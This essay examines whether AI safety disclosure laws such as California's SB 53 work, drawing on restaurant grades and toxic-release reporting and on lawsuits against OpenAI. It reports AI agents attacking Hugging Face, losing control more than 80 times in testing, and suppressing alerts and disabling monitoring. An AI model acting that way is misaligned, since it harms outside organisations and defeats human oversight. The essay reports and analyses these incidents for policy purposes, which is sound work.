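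In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and it is unclear from the public facts who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Legislators could reduce that fear by adding approved evaluators to the list of people with whom employees may safely share information, while holding the evaluators to the duty of confidentiality they already owe the company.

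## Do disclosure mandates change what companies do?

A disclosure rule makes a company safer only if it requires facts that bear on the danger, the company reports them truthfully, somebody is able to use them, and that use gives the company a reason to behave differently. Suppose a law made developers report every time a model escaped a test environment. An accurate report would do no good if nobody read it, and little good if the official who read it had no power to act on it.

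Shen and colleagues sort the usual failures of disclosure mandates into three gaps. In a "specification gap", the rule requires the wrong facts. In an "enforcement gap", nobody makes companies report, or checks that their reports are true. In an "impact gap", companies disclose true and relevant facts, but nothing changes as a result. Shen and colleagues write about training data and draw much of their evidence from other industries, but all three gaps can occur in safety reporting too.

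### How mandates fail

Legislators often ask about training data because they want models to treat people fairly. Current laws mostly require descriptions of the data, but an auditor checking whether a dataset represents a hospital's patients would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even a full inspection might not show whether the model is fair, because developers can correct for unbalanced data during training, and a model trained on balanced data can still be biased. Testing the finished model would show this more directly.

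Shen and colleagues see a warning in the nutrition label, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, nevertheless gave up random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

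Competitors can do some of the checking instead. POM Wonderful, which makes pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over how it advertised a pomegranate drink. But an AI developer can't buy and test a rival's internal research model the way a juice company can buy and test a rival's drink.

Breaking a disclosure rule may also be cheaper for a company than obeying it. Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce its training-data law through the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If admitting the use of pirated books could bring a copyright suit worth millions, a developer might rationally omit the books from its disclosure and risk the penalty. Shen and colleagues give no data showing that developers have done this.

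Even accurate reports can be useless to their readers. American home loans involve 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and have not curbed predatory lending. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that mandates produce. Their critique applies best to ordinary consumers signing forms. Hardly anyone will read a long system card, but that isn't a problem if journalists, academics and officials read it and pass on the important parts. Shen and colleagues recommend designing mandates for such intermediaries.

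Companies can also respond to a rule in ways nobody intended. After US law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could similarly list every conceivable danger for every model, which would be true but wouldn't help anyone tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

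### Evidence from restaurants and factories

The best-known success is in Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998. An inspector scores the kitchen out of 100, and a score of 90 or more earns an A. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. It also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%.

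That last result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. If an outbreak raises a county's annual cases from 100 to 125, cases will fall by 20% when it ends, with or without restaurant grades. The researchers found the same apparent improvement in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

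Ho had already examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and disputes over grades took inspectors away from worse hazards. Ho is also one of Shen's co-authors, so the re-analysis and the three gaps are not entirely independent criticisms of disclosure.

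Factory pollution is a more encouraging case. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The resulting Toxics Release Inventory set no limit on pollution, yet reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

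Investors seem to be part of the explanation. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) estimated that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first published the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did.

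It is hard to say how much of the fall the inventory caused, though. Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, and there was no similar group of exempt factories for comparison. Factories also supplied their own figures, often estimates, so a change in method could look like a drop in pollution. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitor readings in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) and found that the reported reductions did not always appear in the readings.

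The ratings for AI in this table are rough judgements.

| Feature | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | Frontier AI safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple measure for every company | Yes, a letter | Yes, pounds of each chemical | No, each developer chooses its own tests |
| Somebody else does the measuring | Yes, an inspector | No | Rarely |
| The reader bears the risk | Yes | Neighbours do, investors do not | Partly; much of it falls on other people |
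| The reader has a ready response | Eat elsewhere | Sell shares, complain, campaign | Limited for customers, better for officials |

AI disclosure lacks most of what helped in the other two cases. Diners can easily compare two restaurants' letter grades, but OpenAI's "critical" rating for hacking has no agreed equivalent at other companies. Diners also have a personal reason to check the grade, since a dirty kitchen might make them ill, while a business that buys access to a model loses little if the same model breaks into somebody else's computers.

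The stock market could begin to respond to AI developers' disclosures. Anthropic has filed a registration statement, which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofits that are suing five developers, cites a warning in that statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a strong reason to include such warnings, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks. However, share prices would not reflect harm that falls only on people other than the investors.

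### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that describes itself as an industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

In the framework it published in May, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier commits the company to particular safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since then: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

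OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. OpenAI says that framework remains the foundation of its safety work, and that the May document explains how that work fits the legal requirements.

This answer is fair on hacking, where readers did get a rating, though on a different scale. It is less convincing on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk at all, which OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated by attacking Hugging Face.

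OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and outsiders could not tell. That would not obviously excuse OpenAI, because SB 53 includes loss of control among its catastrophic risks. If OpenAI assessed that risk, the report released with each model should probably have included a summary of the assessment. If OpenAI did not assess it, the company seems to have departed from its framework.

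The accusation is still unproven. Under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek fines, so the Midas Project could publish its analysis but not sue for them. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million.

The law did improve on the previous arrangement in one respect. OpenAI had to publish both the promise and the report, so a nonprofit with no inside access could compare them. The nonprofit could then claim that OpenAI had broken the law, rather than only its word as in earlier years, and OpenAI had to respond to that legal claim.

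### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though the case centres on its models' cyberattacks. He had already opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of September he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

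*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two laws in its heading. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law covers public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community or a large number of people. Both laws are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind.

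A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can also rest on a violation of SB 53, because a practice can be "unlawful" if it breaks another statute. But Bonta's main accusations do not depend on SB 53. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

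No court had ruled on these claims when California filed the case. OpenAI's general reply is that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

| Allegation | OpenAI's position | What else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, and this was misleading | It takes misaligned behaviour seriously and has strengthened its safeguards | OpenAI's own August report describes warning signs in May and June |
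| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The figure comes from OpenAI | Nobody outside has confirmed the incidents separately |
| OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages | It has dealt constructively with the attorney general and will continue to | No independent account |

The 80 cases illustrate a specification gap. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so most of these cases probably fell outside that category, though some might have qualified as deception. The attorney general's office learned the total during an investigation. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported any of the cases to the state's emergency office, because those reports are confidential.

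The number also needs care because it includes whatever OpenAI classed as a loss of control during testing. An agent that briefly reached the wrong website might count the same as one that broke into a company. Bonta wants the details that would distinguish such cases. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports his office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions".

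The fines under the Unfair Competition Law may be small. The state has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted another way, such as by the number of customers a false statement misled. Bonta has also asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would matter more to the company than $400,000 in fines.

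Private plaintiffs have fewer options under the same law. According to Shen and colleagues, these plaintiffs must have lost money because of the practice, and can win only a court order or their money back. The four nonprofits asked for a court order. A coalition of 15 states has also put pressure on OpenAI by demanding more transparency, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

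It is too early to say whether any of this has made developers more careful. OpenAI says that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created its framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. If these measures work as described, they are real changes in conduct. But they followed an attack that the victim had exposed, so they are better evidence of publicity's effect on a developer than of SB 53's.

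### Vaguer promises

SB 53's fines for breaking a framework, and a recent lawsuit over misleading safety claims, give developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Suppose a developer releases five models a year and promises to assign each one a tier in four categories. That makes 20 promises a year, and if its staff miss one in 20, it commits one violation a year. A rival that promises to "assess relevant risks as appropriate" may do less work and never commit a violation.

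OpenAI could remove the problem by deleting the tiers from its framework, as long as it published a justification.

There is little evidence yet that the law has had this effect. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 were already vague, so companies evidently did not need the threat of a fine to write them that way. A better test would compare frameworks from before and after January 2026, including those of developers that the law does not cover.

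Shen and colleagues expect a similar response to questions about training data. A developer might answer "publicly available online content", which is true of nearly every large model, or it might list thousands of sources without indicating which ones mattered. The list would comply with the mandate but be too detailed for anyone to use.

Dropping the penalties would not solve this, because readers learn little from a promise that a company can break without penalty, however precise it is. Legislators would do better to limit how vague a promise can be, for example by requiring developers to publish a result for each of several named risks. A developer would then gain nothing by leaving a risk out. But legislators or officials would have to choose the risks, and they might choose badly or fail to update the list. Legislators could also reduce the fine for a developer that reports its own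 lapse, so that a precise promise would be less dangerous to make.

Warnings, like promises, carry a legal risk. Bonta cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's statements about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company could have foreseen the attack. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The nonprofits' complaint quotes similar warnings by the heads of several developers.

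Using these statements in court is legitimate, since a company that knows of a danger has more reason to guard against it. Their use also shows that at least some readers can act on what developers publish. But other companies' lawyers will have noticed which documents ended up in court. A developer with an unflattering monitoring result now has more reason not to publish it, unless a rule requires it to.

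### When publication passes for safety

A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still be dangerous. For example, OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra was useful information, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards such a model needs.

Critics of technology companies call it "transparency-washing" when a company publishes information that creates an illusion of change. A company can reassure an official with a long report that the official has no time to read, much as a lender can point to a signed form that the borrower never understood. Legislators may also be drawn to disclosure laws, because such laws cost the government little and let them say that they have dealt with the problem.

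California's experience offers some evidence against this worry. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when the state's advisers recommended outside assessments and faster, wider incident reports, and the attorney general sued the state's best-known AI developer. The published documents gave critics material to use and do not seem to have reassured them much, though critics might have been less suspicious of the same reports in a year with less alarming news than 2026.

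Los Angeles used hygiene grades to inform diners, but its inspectors could also close a restaurant that posed an immediate danger, whatever its grade. SB 53 gives no official a comparable power over an AI developer, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta has had to ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.
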